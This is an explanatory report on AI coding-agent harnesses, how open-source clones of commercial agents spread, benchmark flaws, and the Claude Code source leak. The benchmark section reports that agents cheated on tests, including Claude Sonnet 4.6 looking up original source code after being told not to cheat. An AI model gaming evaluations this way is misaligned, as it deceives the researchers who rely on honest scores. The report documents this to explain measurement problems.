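# How agent harnesses spread to open-weight models and small groups

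## What is an agent harness, and what does someone need to copy one?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or check whether its answer works. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model's output specifies, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is complete or the run reaches a limit. That software is the harness, also called a scaffold. The best-known harnesses are built for writing code: Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google.

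Harnesses are far easier to reproduce than models. Training a leading model takes a laboratory's staff and computing power, whereas a harness is an ordinary program, and a working one can fit on two printed pages. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download, so a person or small group can combine a free harness with a free model and have an agent in an afternoon, though it may not perform well.

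Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and define a harness as everything in an agent except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. A harness must have a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, because otherwise the system answers once and stops. It must also have tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself, rather than only produce text. It must manage what enters and leaves the context window, the most text the model can consider at once. And it needs at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Under this definition, a harness is still a harness when its user swaps one model for another.

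Researchers also use "harness" for the software that tests and grades an agent. This software, called an evaluation harness, runs the whole agent, including the agent harness around its model.

### One task, step by step

Django, a widely used Python toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Fixing this bug is one of the test problems discussed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the bug is small enough to follow a harness's work on it from start to finish. This example uses mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness from a team at Princeton and Stanford. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, a command line for running other programs.

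The harness first assembles two messages. The system prompt gives standing instructions on how to respond, and the other message describes the fault. Before every call to the model, the harness checks its limits on steps and cost, then sends the messages. The model might return a line of reasoning and a command that searches the project for "UsernameValidator". This command is the tool call, and it is only text until the harness runs it. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains that the harness picks the command out of the response. The harness then runs the command and appends the output to the list of messages.

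On the next round the model receives the whole list, now including the name of the file that the search found. It can print the file and find a text pattern that ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. It can then replace the `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and run a short script to confirm that the bad username now fails. Each of these actions takes another round of the loop. When the model signals that it is finished, the harness produces an exit message and the loop ends. The loop also ends if the run exhausts its budget, and recent versions also stop the run after a time limit or several malformed commands in a row.

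Resending the whole history makes long runs expensive. If every step adds *k* tokens (the pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's input and output), *n* steps send a total of *kn*(*n*+1)/2 tokens. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each produce a history of 100,000 tokens but about five million tokens of input. Storing intermediate results in a KV cache avoids much of the reprocessing.

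### The seven parts

Barbaste and colleagues divide every harness into seven subsystems and record the smallest and largest form of each. Their comparison includes the commercial products and the open-source harnesses OpenHands, Aider, Hermes and Pi. It also covers Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other harnesses and is not counted among the eleven.

| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
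|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions; decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: one plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with actions in parallel |
| Model integration | Builds the prompt and connects to the model's provider | mini-SWE-agent: one call through a shared library, one template | Hermes: five hand-built connection types and 29 provider profiles |
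| Tools | Define and execute what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: bash | Claude Code: 43 tools, some loaded only on demand; Codex CLI: tool calls run as program code |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window; keeps knowledge between sessions | mini-SWE-agent: the full history, without a cap | Codex CLI: a memory that the agent maintains across sessions; Gemini CLI: graph-based condensing of the context |
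| Safety | Decides what may run and isolates it | mini-SWE-agent: cost and step limits | Codex CLI: written rules, a model that reviews approvals, and isolation on three operating systems |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start other agents; Omnigent: coordination across vendors |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | mini-SWE-agent: interchangeable Python components | Pi: almost everything is an extension; Codex CLI: a marketplace for plugins |

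Harnesses vary widely in size. Codex CLI has about 1.1 million lines of code, while the makers of the much smaller mini-SWE-agent report a score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Self-reported scores from spring 2026 were 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex CLI. These results came from different models on different dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses, but they show that a harness needs very little code to be useful. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the extra code in the big products to safety, user experience and extensibility. They also found no general-purpose agent framework in any of the eleven harnesses, so someone copying one doesn't need to obtain a special library first.

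Because mini-SWE-agent never prunes its history, it arguably fails Macedo's requirement of active context management. Macedo warns that systems of this kind are brittle on long tasks.

### What a copy needs

Someone who wants their own version of a commercial coding agent needs model weights, a harness, computing power, and the skill to make them work together.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, in which case others can use and adapt the model but can't recreate it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service or a licensed host's. Claude is a closed model, so even a perfect copy of Claude Code's software would not include it. Whoever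 copies the software must either pay for access to Claude on its developer's terms or use an open-weight model instead.

A harness is free to copy when its makers publish it. The SWE-agent project distributes mini-SWE-agent through the public index of Python packages, where one command installs it. OpenJarvis has already ported it into its own code, in about 330 lines. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have all developed harnesses in the open, but companies can stop doing so. Google is moving Gemini CLI's users to a closed successor, Antigravity CLI, although the older program's open code is still available.

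Even with a free harness, every run uses computing power. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs inside mini-SWE-agent, and gave each run 20 processors, 60 gigabytes of memory and up to six hours. The average charge for the model ranged from $0.03 per task for GPT 5 mini to $27.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $6 to $5,400 for all 200 tasks. Using an open-weight model avoids the developer's fee, but the user still has to pay for hardware or hosting. Quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits, reduces the memory the model needs but makes it somewhat less accurate.

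The skill required is harder to estimate. *Minimal agent*, a free guide by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, teaches readers to build an agent in about 60 lines. In an article published by O'Reilly, the developer Ivan Leo estimates that the work takes 30 minutes. Both are describing a first prototype. Running agents reliably and in bulk is harder, even for specialists. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety report in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that they had to repair faults in Harbor, the public framework they used to run their tests. They then checked their set-up by reproducing a score that OpenAI had published.

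The code, tutorials and open weights can spread for only the cost of storage and download. Closed weights spread only if someone leaks or steals them, and each new group has to acquire its own machine time and working experience.

### Why one model gets several scores

The largest effect probably comes from having a loop at all. OpenJarvis' *mini_swe_agent* reports success rates on SWE-bench of about 30% when a model must write its repair blind, and about 77% for leading models that can read files, run tests and try again. These are round figures from project documentation that describes no experiment, but it is plausible that a loop improves results.

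Two full harnesses can also produce very different results with the same model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminus 2, a harness that the makers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench released for use with any model. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that replacing Codex CLI with Terminus 2, while keeping the OpenAI model fixed, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the model could evidently do the work in either harness but ran out of time in Terminus 2.

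Besides time, a harness controls which tools the model has, how much of the history is kept and whether the message format matches the one the model learned in training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says Terminal-Bench results are harder to interpret because some harnesses also adjust how much reasoning the model does, in ways that an evaluator cannot correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that model scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the token limits. Because all three changed together, it is unclear how much the harness contributed.

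The SWE-bench team keeps a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models. Terminal-Bench instead scores each combination of model and harness. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results include GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The combined score is more useful to someone assembling a copy, because they will be using a model and a harness together.

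### The benchmarks and their flaws

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem only if its fix passes tests that the model is not shown. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 difficult problems and evidence that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems.

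SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from the history of feature changes in software projects, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI first recommended it as the replacement. In July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and an isolated computing environment, where the agent must do a complete job such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists 89 tasks in versions 2.0 and 2.1, a new set of 74 in version 3.0 from July 2026, and 66 in version 4.0 from August.

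In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite, given only each finished program and its documentation. When it launched in May 2026, none of nine closed models tested fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

Some of the flaws lower scores because the tests reject correct work. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change when it was given only the identifier of the Django username problem.

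The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. About 82 of those were flawed, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is flawed. On SWE-bench Pro, leading models reached 80.3%, although only 72.6% of the tasks were sound by OpenAI's lower count of broken ones. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, which is possible where the tests check too little.

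Benchmark defects seem to affect scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes, the instructions specified one database language but the tests required another. Repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means no change). Contamination is a greater danger to rankings because it favours whichever model saw more of the answers.

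Agents can also cheat during the test. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed so often that the researchers decided to block internet access. Terminal-Bench 2.0 allowed internet access. After several cases of cheating, its organisers announced in their *Leaderboard integrity update* that every passing trial must include a record of what the agent did.

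## How do open-source copies of commercial agents appear, and how fast?

Developers copying a commercial agent may start from the company's own published code, research papers, or just a demonstration video. The starting point affects how quickly the copy appears and how much of the original it contains. The leak of Claude Code's source also helped imitators, but much copying needs only material that companies and researchers chose to publish.

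### Published code and forks

The quickest way to copy a harness is to take the original code. OpenAI develops Codex CLI publicly. Google released Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, even in a commercial product. A new team can therefore start a fork, its own copy of the whole program, and develop it in a different direction.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, describe Qwen Code as a fork of Gemini CLI that supports Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fork lets people use Google's agent loop, tools and context management with models that anyone can download, and they can also connect it to a model on their own machine. It remains usable despite Google's move to a closed successor, because the licence still covers the released code.

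A fork starts with all of the original's code, but the original keeps changing. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tracked Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, and found that they averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The median review of a proposed change took less than four hours. A fork's maintainers have to merge the original's changes, write their own equivalents or do without them.

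Developers can also build on a vendor's harness without copying its source. OpenAI distributes a Python package that starts and controls Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK offers Claude Code's tools, agent loop and context management as a library. This takes less work than cloning, but the developer still depends on the vendor.

### Papers and shared conventions

Much of the design of a modern harness was public before the commercial products existed. Barbaste and colleagues trace the loop of reasoning and action in most current agents to the ReAct paper. SWE-agent contributed file viewers and editors designed for models rather than people, and the CodeAct paper proposed that agents write their actions as code. Barbaste and colleagues also print a working 90-line harness for readers to adapt.

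Companies also publish design advice. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic published four engineering articles that recommended, among other things, a hand-written loop, a small set of well-chosen tools, and looking up files when the agent needs them instead of indexing them in advance. The harnesses of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral closely match this advice. Barbaste and colleagues leave open whether the other companies followed Anthropic or reached the same conclusions from their own experience.

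Shared file formats and protocols let a new harness use work that people did for an older one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect a harness to outside tools and data. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file of instructions for a particular kind of task, and sometimes scripts. Most harnesses that support skills show the model only a short description at first, and load the full instructions when a task needs them. Users can often reuse skills they wrote for one harness in another.

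In July 2026, nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied supported SKILL.md, and eight supported MCP. Aider and mini-SWE-agent support neither, while Pi accepts skills and deliberately rejects MCP. The two conventions were tied in April, and the researchers' conclusion that skills have since overtaken MCP depends on Pi, which they had only just added to their sample. Both conventions are widespread, but the counts don't show that developers are abandoning one for the other.

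Six of the eleven harnesses also support the Agent Client Protocol, which was designed to connect agents to code editors. OpenHands can use it to run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably inside its own conversations, so nobody has to copy those harnesses.

### Running another company's model

A harness sends requests to a model through an API, an interface with a fixed format for messages, tool definitions and replies. If an open-weight model's server uses the same format as the original vendor's API, the user can switch the harness to that model by changing the server address and model name in the settings, without changing the harness's code. Many servers accept OpenAI's format, and some accept Anthropic's.

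OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* describes how developers used an Anthropic-compatible interface to run Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, inside Claude Code. The setup worked, but engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks concluded that Claude Code wasn't the best tool for Kimi. OpenHands makes a competing harness, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the case shows that a model can work in a harness without performing at its best.

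People use agent harnesses such as Hermes and Claude Code with models from other companies. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, ran its LongCat-2.0 model under a false name on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. According to aicentral's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience*, the model ranked first by monthly calls among Hermes users and second among Claude Code users. These rankings count only OpenRouter traffic, so they exclude everyone who connects to Anthropic directly.

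OpenCode is an open-source coding harness built to work with any model. Its MIT licence allows almost any reuse, and it connects to more than 75 model providers. In mid-2026, aicentral reported that it had 180,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and 7.5 million developers a month. A star is a one-click bookmark, so it measures attention. The monthly figure comes closer to measuring use, but aicentral doesn't explain how it was counted.

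Supporting every model takes a lot of special handling. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode has nine base prompts for different model families and tools that vary by model. OpenCode also sends all its providers' caching instructions at once, and each server uses the ones it supports. Pi can use a Claude subscription by sending requests that look like Claude Code's, a practice Anthropic has tried to block.

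### Devin and OpenDevin

The start-up Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) presented it as a fully autonomous engineer and claimed a new best result on SWE-bench. Few people could check these claims. According to E2B's *Open-source alternatives to Devin*, only a few selected users had access, and most people knew Devin from its demonstration video.

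OpenDevin, the best-known copy, began on the day Devin was announced. Neubig writes in *One Year of OpenHands* that Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, members of the Qwen team, started the project on 12 March. According to its GitHub record (OpenDevin, 2024), the project was created at 03:33 UTC on 13 March, which was still the evening of 12 March in the United States.

The open-source copy of Devin had nothing to run at first. Hevesi (2024), in *From README to open source movement*, interviewed three early contributors. One of them, Robert Brennan, remembered finding a single paragraph that promised to build an open-source Devin. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, then offered to have Claude produce a Devin-like interface that same night so that other people could start working on it. The result was a mock-up with no working agent behind it. Brennan thought the early interface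 helped attract contributors, as did the video, because it let everybody know which features to build.

OpenDevin's developers copied Devin's appearance from its video but drew on existing research for the parts of the agent they couldn't see. Xingyao Wang, then a doctoral student, spent an hour with the video trying to work out how Cognition prompted the model. He was already researching coding agents and joined OpenDevin partly to put his earlier work to use. Other imitations of Devin appeared at a similar speed. E2B reports that the creator of one, Devika, had a first version in about 20 hours.

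By July 2024, OpenDevin had grown enough for Neubig, Brennan and Wang to found a company, All Hands AI, which Neubig announced on 15 July (*Introducing All Hands AI*, 2024). They later renamed the project OpenHands. After a year it had more than 50,000 stars, 3,500 recorded code changes and 250 contributors.

Neubig told Hevesi that the project already had a "ridiculous number of stars" when it consisted of one introductory file, so the early stars can't have reflected the quality of the software. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) still selected OpenHands and two other open-source systems because each had more than 30,000 stars, which its researchers took as a sign of strong community acceptance. They gave each system up to 30 minutes per task. They adapted one task from a Devin demonstration but did not test Devin, so the results can't show whether OpenHands had caught up with it.

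### Deep Research and Open Deep Research

OpenAI's Deep Research searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. Google released a similar product with the same name first, in December 2024. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of open models, published *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) on 4 February, and the post dates OpenAI's release to the day before. The team gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's results and publish the harness, although the post calls the work a "24h+" sprint.

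Hugging Face's agent is the only one of the three clones whose builders published a score at launch on the same test as the original. The test, GAIA, has questions that require an assistant to find and combine several pieces of information. One asks which fruits in a particular painting were also on the 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner, and the solver first has to identify the liner from a film. Hugging Face's agent answered 55.15% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 67.36% for Deep Research. The best previous open system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had reached about 46%. In a day or so, the Hugging Face team closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between that system and OpenAI's.

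The team saved time by building on existing work. It took its web browser and file reader from Magentic-One with few changes, and it already had smolagents, its own library for building agents. From the research on CodeAct it took the idea of letting the model write actions as code, so an agent that needs 20 web searches can write one short program instead of 20 requests. When the team switched the same system back to individual requests in JSON, a standard data format, its score dropped by about 22 percentage points to 33%. That drop was nearly twice the remaining gap between the code-writing version and OpenAI's system.

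The first version's browser could read only text, so it couldn't use the visual layout of a page. Hugging Face wrote that full parity would take time. Users of the public demo reported long queues, followed by errors because the agent had collected too much text. In one case it tried to send 419,624 tokens to a model that accepted 128,000. Other users couldn't run the program on their own computers and asked for instructions.

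It was also only partly open. Hugging Face had opened the harness, but the team's launch post says that the 55% result used o1, a closed OpenAI model, so anyone who wanted that score still had to pay OpenAI. The team listed tests with open models such as DeepSeek R1 as future work. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* nevertheless reported that the copy relied on open-source models.

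Tom's Guide reported in a headline that ChatGPT's Deep Research "got an open source replica" in "just 24 hours". The time is about right for the first working version, but "replica" is too strong for a system that scored 12 points lower than Deep Research.

### Manus and OpenManus

Manus, a general-purpose agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, opened to invited users in the first week of March 2025. Thompson, in *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days*, dates the launch of OpenManus, an open-source alternative, to 6 March. Members of MetaGPT, a group that already had a popular open-source agent framework, built OpenManus and advertised it as a way to get the same kind of agent without an invitation.

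The early project page, MetaGPT's *OpenManus*, credits four team members who "built it within 3 hours". In a later version, also titled *OpenManus*, Liang, Xiang and colleagues write that they launched a prototype in three hours and are still building. The later wording is more believable, but it leaves out the time the team had spent on agents before Manus appeared, which probably explains much of the speed.

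Both pages call OpenManus "a simple implementation". It did not include a model, so users needed access to one through an outside API to run it. The claim that its developers built it in three hours came without a benchmark comparison with Manus, so it is not evidence of how well the agent worked.

Thompson counts more than 16,000 stars for OpenManus within two days and 33,000 in under ten. A free alternative to a product with a waiting list was bound to attract interest. Stars don't measure how many people installed OpenManus or completed a task with it.

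### Ninety days of copying between harnesses

Developers also copy individual features, which can be easier to document than the cloning of whole products. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 source code of eight harnesses, and by July had added Hermes, Pi and OpenCode to the study. In July they found much more direct evidence of copying than in April, when most similarities looked like independent discoveries.

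Many of the copied features, including hooks and plan mode, came from Claude Code. Hooks are points in the loop where the harness runs a user's own script, for example before each tool call. In plan mode, the agent can read files but not change them while it prepares a plan.

| Feature | Source | Adopter | How close the copy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of hook events | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Identical wording |
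| Saved sessions and settings | Claude Code | Codex CLI | An importer finds Claude Code's files and converts them |
| Plan mode | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Similar way of working |
| Format for describing plugins | Claude Code | OpenHands | Same format, so OpenHands can read Claude Code's plugins |
| Tool for delegating a task | Claude Code | OpenHands | Same definition of the tool's inputs |
| Division of the prompt into fixed and changing parts, to save reprocessing | Claude Code | OpenHands | Same dividing line |
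| Skills folder | Claude Code | OpenCode | OpenCode reads Claude Code's folder directly |
| Matching of text for edits | OpenCode | Hermes | Hermes' code comments credit OpenCode |
| Automatic approval of commands | Codex CLI | Hermes | Hermes' code comments credit Codex |

Most of this evidence is strong. Two teams might both invent hooks, but they are unlikely to choose the same name for every event by chance, and an importer for Claude Code's session files exists only to bring over Claude Code's users. The comments in Hermes openly acknowledge borrowing. They also credit OpenClaw for a prompt and Goose, another open-source agent, for a way of giving the model hints about its context.

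Companies also copy from each other's commercial agents, as open-source projects do. OpenAI has its own models and a large engineering staff, but it still copied a competitor's names for hook events and built a converter for that competitor's saved files. It probably did this for much the same reason a small open-source project would, so that users who have already written scripts and settings can switch without starting again.

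Barbaste and colleagues also count how many harnesses had certain features at each date, and they conclude that a distinctive feature now stays novel for only weeks. Plan modes spread from two to all four of the harnesses made by major model providers, and automatic approval by a model spread from Claude Code to Codex. All of these harnesses were in the study from the start, so the increases reflect features that were added during the study. The ability to restore files to an earlier point in a session appears to have spread from one harness to three, but the two additions, Hermes and OpenCode, were not in the April sample and may already have had the feature.

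Two snapshots ninety days apart also can't show whether a feature took one week or ten to spread. They support the more modest claim that within three months, developers of major harnesses adopted several of their competitors' features, sometimes word for word.

### Does a quick clone perform as well?

A claim that someone cloned an agent in a day can mean that the copy looks like the original, works in a similar way, or completes the same tasks as often. A screenshot is enough to show a copied interface, and source code or documentation can show a copied design. Showing equal performance requires testing both systems on the same tasks, ideally with the same limits on time and cost.

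None of the three projects showed that it had equalled the original in a day. OpenDevin copied Devin's interface within days, but its developers could only guess at Devin's design. OpenManus was a working agent of the same general kind as Manus, but it was not shown to match it. Open Deep Research had the best evidence of how it compared with the original, and it scored lower.

Part of Open Deep Research's remaining gap probably came from the model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, to train a version of its o3 model specifically for web tasks. *Agents Go Deep* notes that Hugging Face's project did not attempt to reproduce this training. A TechCrunch report quoted in the discussion thread *Open Deep Research* (2025) called o3 the crucial component that the copies lacked. But Hugging Face's browser was also much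 weaker. Because the two systems differed in both model and harness, their launch scores alone can't show how much of the 12-point gap each one caused.

Later work suggests that training can matter more than the size of the model. IBM's *Deep research on a dime* describes Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba whose model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. Its developers report that it matches or beats typical commercial deep research agents on several benchmarks, though strong scores don't guarantee equally good reports. They trained the model for deep research, which takes far longer than the day Hugging Face spent on its harness.

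A copier who has the whole harness may not need to keep up with every new feature. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The number of solved problems did not increase significantly over time, and some early releases did better than later ones. Token use and the number of tool calls nearly doubled. Releases with many new features tended to solve somewhat more problems (a correlation of 0.44), but the gains did not last.

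The experiment used 50 problems, each worth two percentage points, so it could easily have missed a small gain. It also measured only bug fixing, and many new features serve other purposes, such as safety or convenience. Even so, a team that forked an early version of Qwen Code and ignored every later release would have lost little on this test, and each fix would have cost less.

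## What did leaked prompts and source code give to imitators?

Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source, but outsiders have seen how parts of it work. Some people collect the system prompts of commercial agents and post them in public repositories on GitHub and similar sites. Anthropic has also twice released a copy of Claude Code from which anyone could recover readable source code. Source code shows more than a prompt does because it includes the rest of the harness as well as the instructions given to the model.

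### Collections of system prompts

*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Claude Code's system prompts cover tone, tools and the model's working context. Some instructions are very specific. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which makes a competing agent, describes an "Undercover Mode" that instructs the model to leave Anthropic's codenames and any credit to AI out of its contributions to public projects.

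IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reports that repositories have collected Claude's internal prompts, which it says show how the model "is trained and guided". The prompts can show how Anthropic guides the model but not how Anthropic trained it, because the harness sends them to a model that is already trained, and they contain none of the examples or rewards used in training.

A reader can check a collected prompt from an open harness, such as Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, against the original file, but for a closed product the reader usually has only the collector's word. Comparing copies from different collectors doesn't settle the question. Two genuine copies can differ, because a harness may assemble its prompt from parts that vary with the version and the user's settings, and two copies can be identical because one collector copied the other. Finding the same text in the program the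 company shipped is much better evidence, but only for that version.

Prompts are also becoming a less complete record of how a harness behaves. Barbaste and colleagues compared source code from April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving behavioural rules out of the prompt and into configuration, where someone who has only the prompt won't see them.

### How Claude Code's source got out

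Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, in a compressed form that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that lets developers turn compressed code back into the original. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this exposed more than 512,000 lines of source code in nearly 2,000 files of TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript.

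Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X at about 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time, according to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026). *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March. The difference may come from time zones, since it was 1:23 a.m. in California when Shou posted.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The company said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that the team had performed one of the manual steps in its release process incorrectly. An early theory, which Kilo repeats, blamed a fault in Bun, the software that Anthropic uses to package the program.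 Trend Micro instead says that Bun produces source maps by default and that Anthropic's settings lacked a rule to exclude them from the package. This explanation fits Cherny's account better.

According to The Innovation Attorney, Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code and showed how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. The following month, GitHub (2025) applied a takedown notice from Anthropic to a network of 438 repositories.

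### Mirrors and takedowns

Developers copied the 2026 code to GitHub within hours, but reports of the number of copies vary widely. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000 forks, while Kilo gives 82,000 for the main mirror alone. GitHub's takedown note gives about 8,100 repositories for the entire network. GitHub's figure is the most reliable because GitHub hosted the copies and had to identify the ones it was disabling, although some of those repositories contained no leaked code.

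Anthropic sought the removal of repositories from GitHub under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright holder ask a website to remove material without first going to court. GitHub promises in *A Better DMCA Process* not to disable forks automatically unless the notice explicitly includes them. Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright as much as the parent repository did, and the network of parent and forks had more than 100 repositories, so GitHub disabled all 8,100 of them. Some accounts mistakenly give that figure as the number of takedown notices.

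The takedown also hit developers who had done nothing wrong. People who had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository received notices. One of these forks held only skills, examples and documentation, according to PiunikaWeb. Cherny said that Anthropic had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic then cut its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report reprinted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That was about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Jenkins reports that takedowns affected 47,288 GitHub repositories in all of 2025. This case briefly affected about a sixth as many.

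The code remained available after the copies were removed from GitHub. The Innovation Attorney reports that GitLawb, a decentralised code-sharing service, publicly refused to remove its copy. In July, Barbaste and colleagues studied Claude Code using what they call a circulated source snapshot, which presumably came from the leak.

### The claw-code rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite Claude Code's core in Python and published the result as claw-code. Accounts agree that the first version took hours but differ on whether Jin started before or after Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies. Claw-code's stars, like those of OpenManus, measure attention, and Dykema's *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026) says that it collected 100,000 in a day.

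Jin's first version was incomplete, and the project soon changed direction. By 9 April, a copy of the project's documentation, *Claw Code*, described a Rust version as the main program and the Python code as a companion. The developers were still tracking in a separate file how closely the Rust version matched the program it was modeled on.

PiunikaWeb and The Innovation Attorney seem to have confused OpenCode with claw-code when they described OpenCode as a rewrite that followed the leak. OpenCode's popularity is therefore not evidence that the leak produced a successful competitor.

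### What was in the code, and what was missing

The leak exposed most of what a developer would need to understand Claude Code as a program. Some of the leaked parts would be useful with any model, while others work only with Anthropic's service. The table combines findings from Kilo and IBTimes UK.

| Part of the harness | What readers found | Use with another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Files that point to stored knowledge; checks of the agent's memory against the current code; consolidation of memories while the user is idle | The design could carry over |
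| Tools and permissions | Tool definitions and the logic that decides what may run | The design could carry over, but open harnesses already had equivalents |
| Coordination | A system for running several agents together | The design could carry over, but open harnesses already had equivalents |
| Unreleased features | 44 feature flags (switches that turn features on or off), including some for agents that work in the background | They show what Anthropic was planning |
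| Protection against imitation | Decoy tools, and a check that requests come from the genuine program | Little |
| Login | The process for signing in to Anthropic's service | None |

Claude Code could add fake tool definitions to its prompts to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's traffic. Anyone who recorded the traffic would collect false data along with the real data. Now that the method is public, competitors can find and remove the fakes.

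The leak did not include the Claude model. Jenkins writes that the files did not relate to Anthropic's models, and 9to5Google reports that they did not seem to include Claude's model data. The code contained codenames for several models and some of their test results, but no account of the leak mentions model weights or training data.

Developers who downloaded a copy also couldn't be sure it was authentic. One reader of Kilo's timeline warned that someone might have tampered with the forks. Attackers had already registered npm packages with names similar to those of the packages needed to compile the leaked code.

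### Is an AI rewrite a copy?

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Anthropic can therefore claim copyright in the text of its program, but it can't stop others from building an agent that consolidates its memories while the user is away. The law firm Dykema considers Anthropic's case against complete copies strong, but the case against claw-code is more complicated.

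AI wrote much of Claude Code, which complicates any copyright claim over it. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and Cherny has said that it wrote all of his recent contributions. Dykema argues that Anthropic can still claim copyright in the choices its engineers made when they selected, arranged and revised the code. A complete copy would include all of those choices, but a rewrite might include only some, and a court would have to decide which of them a human had made.

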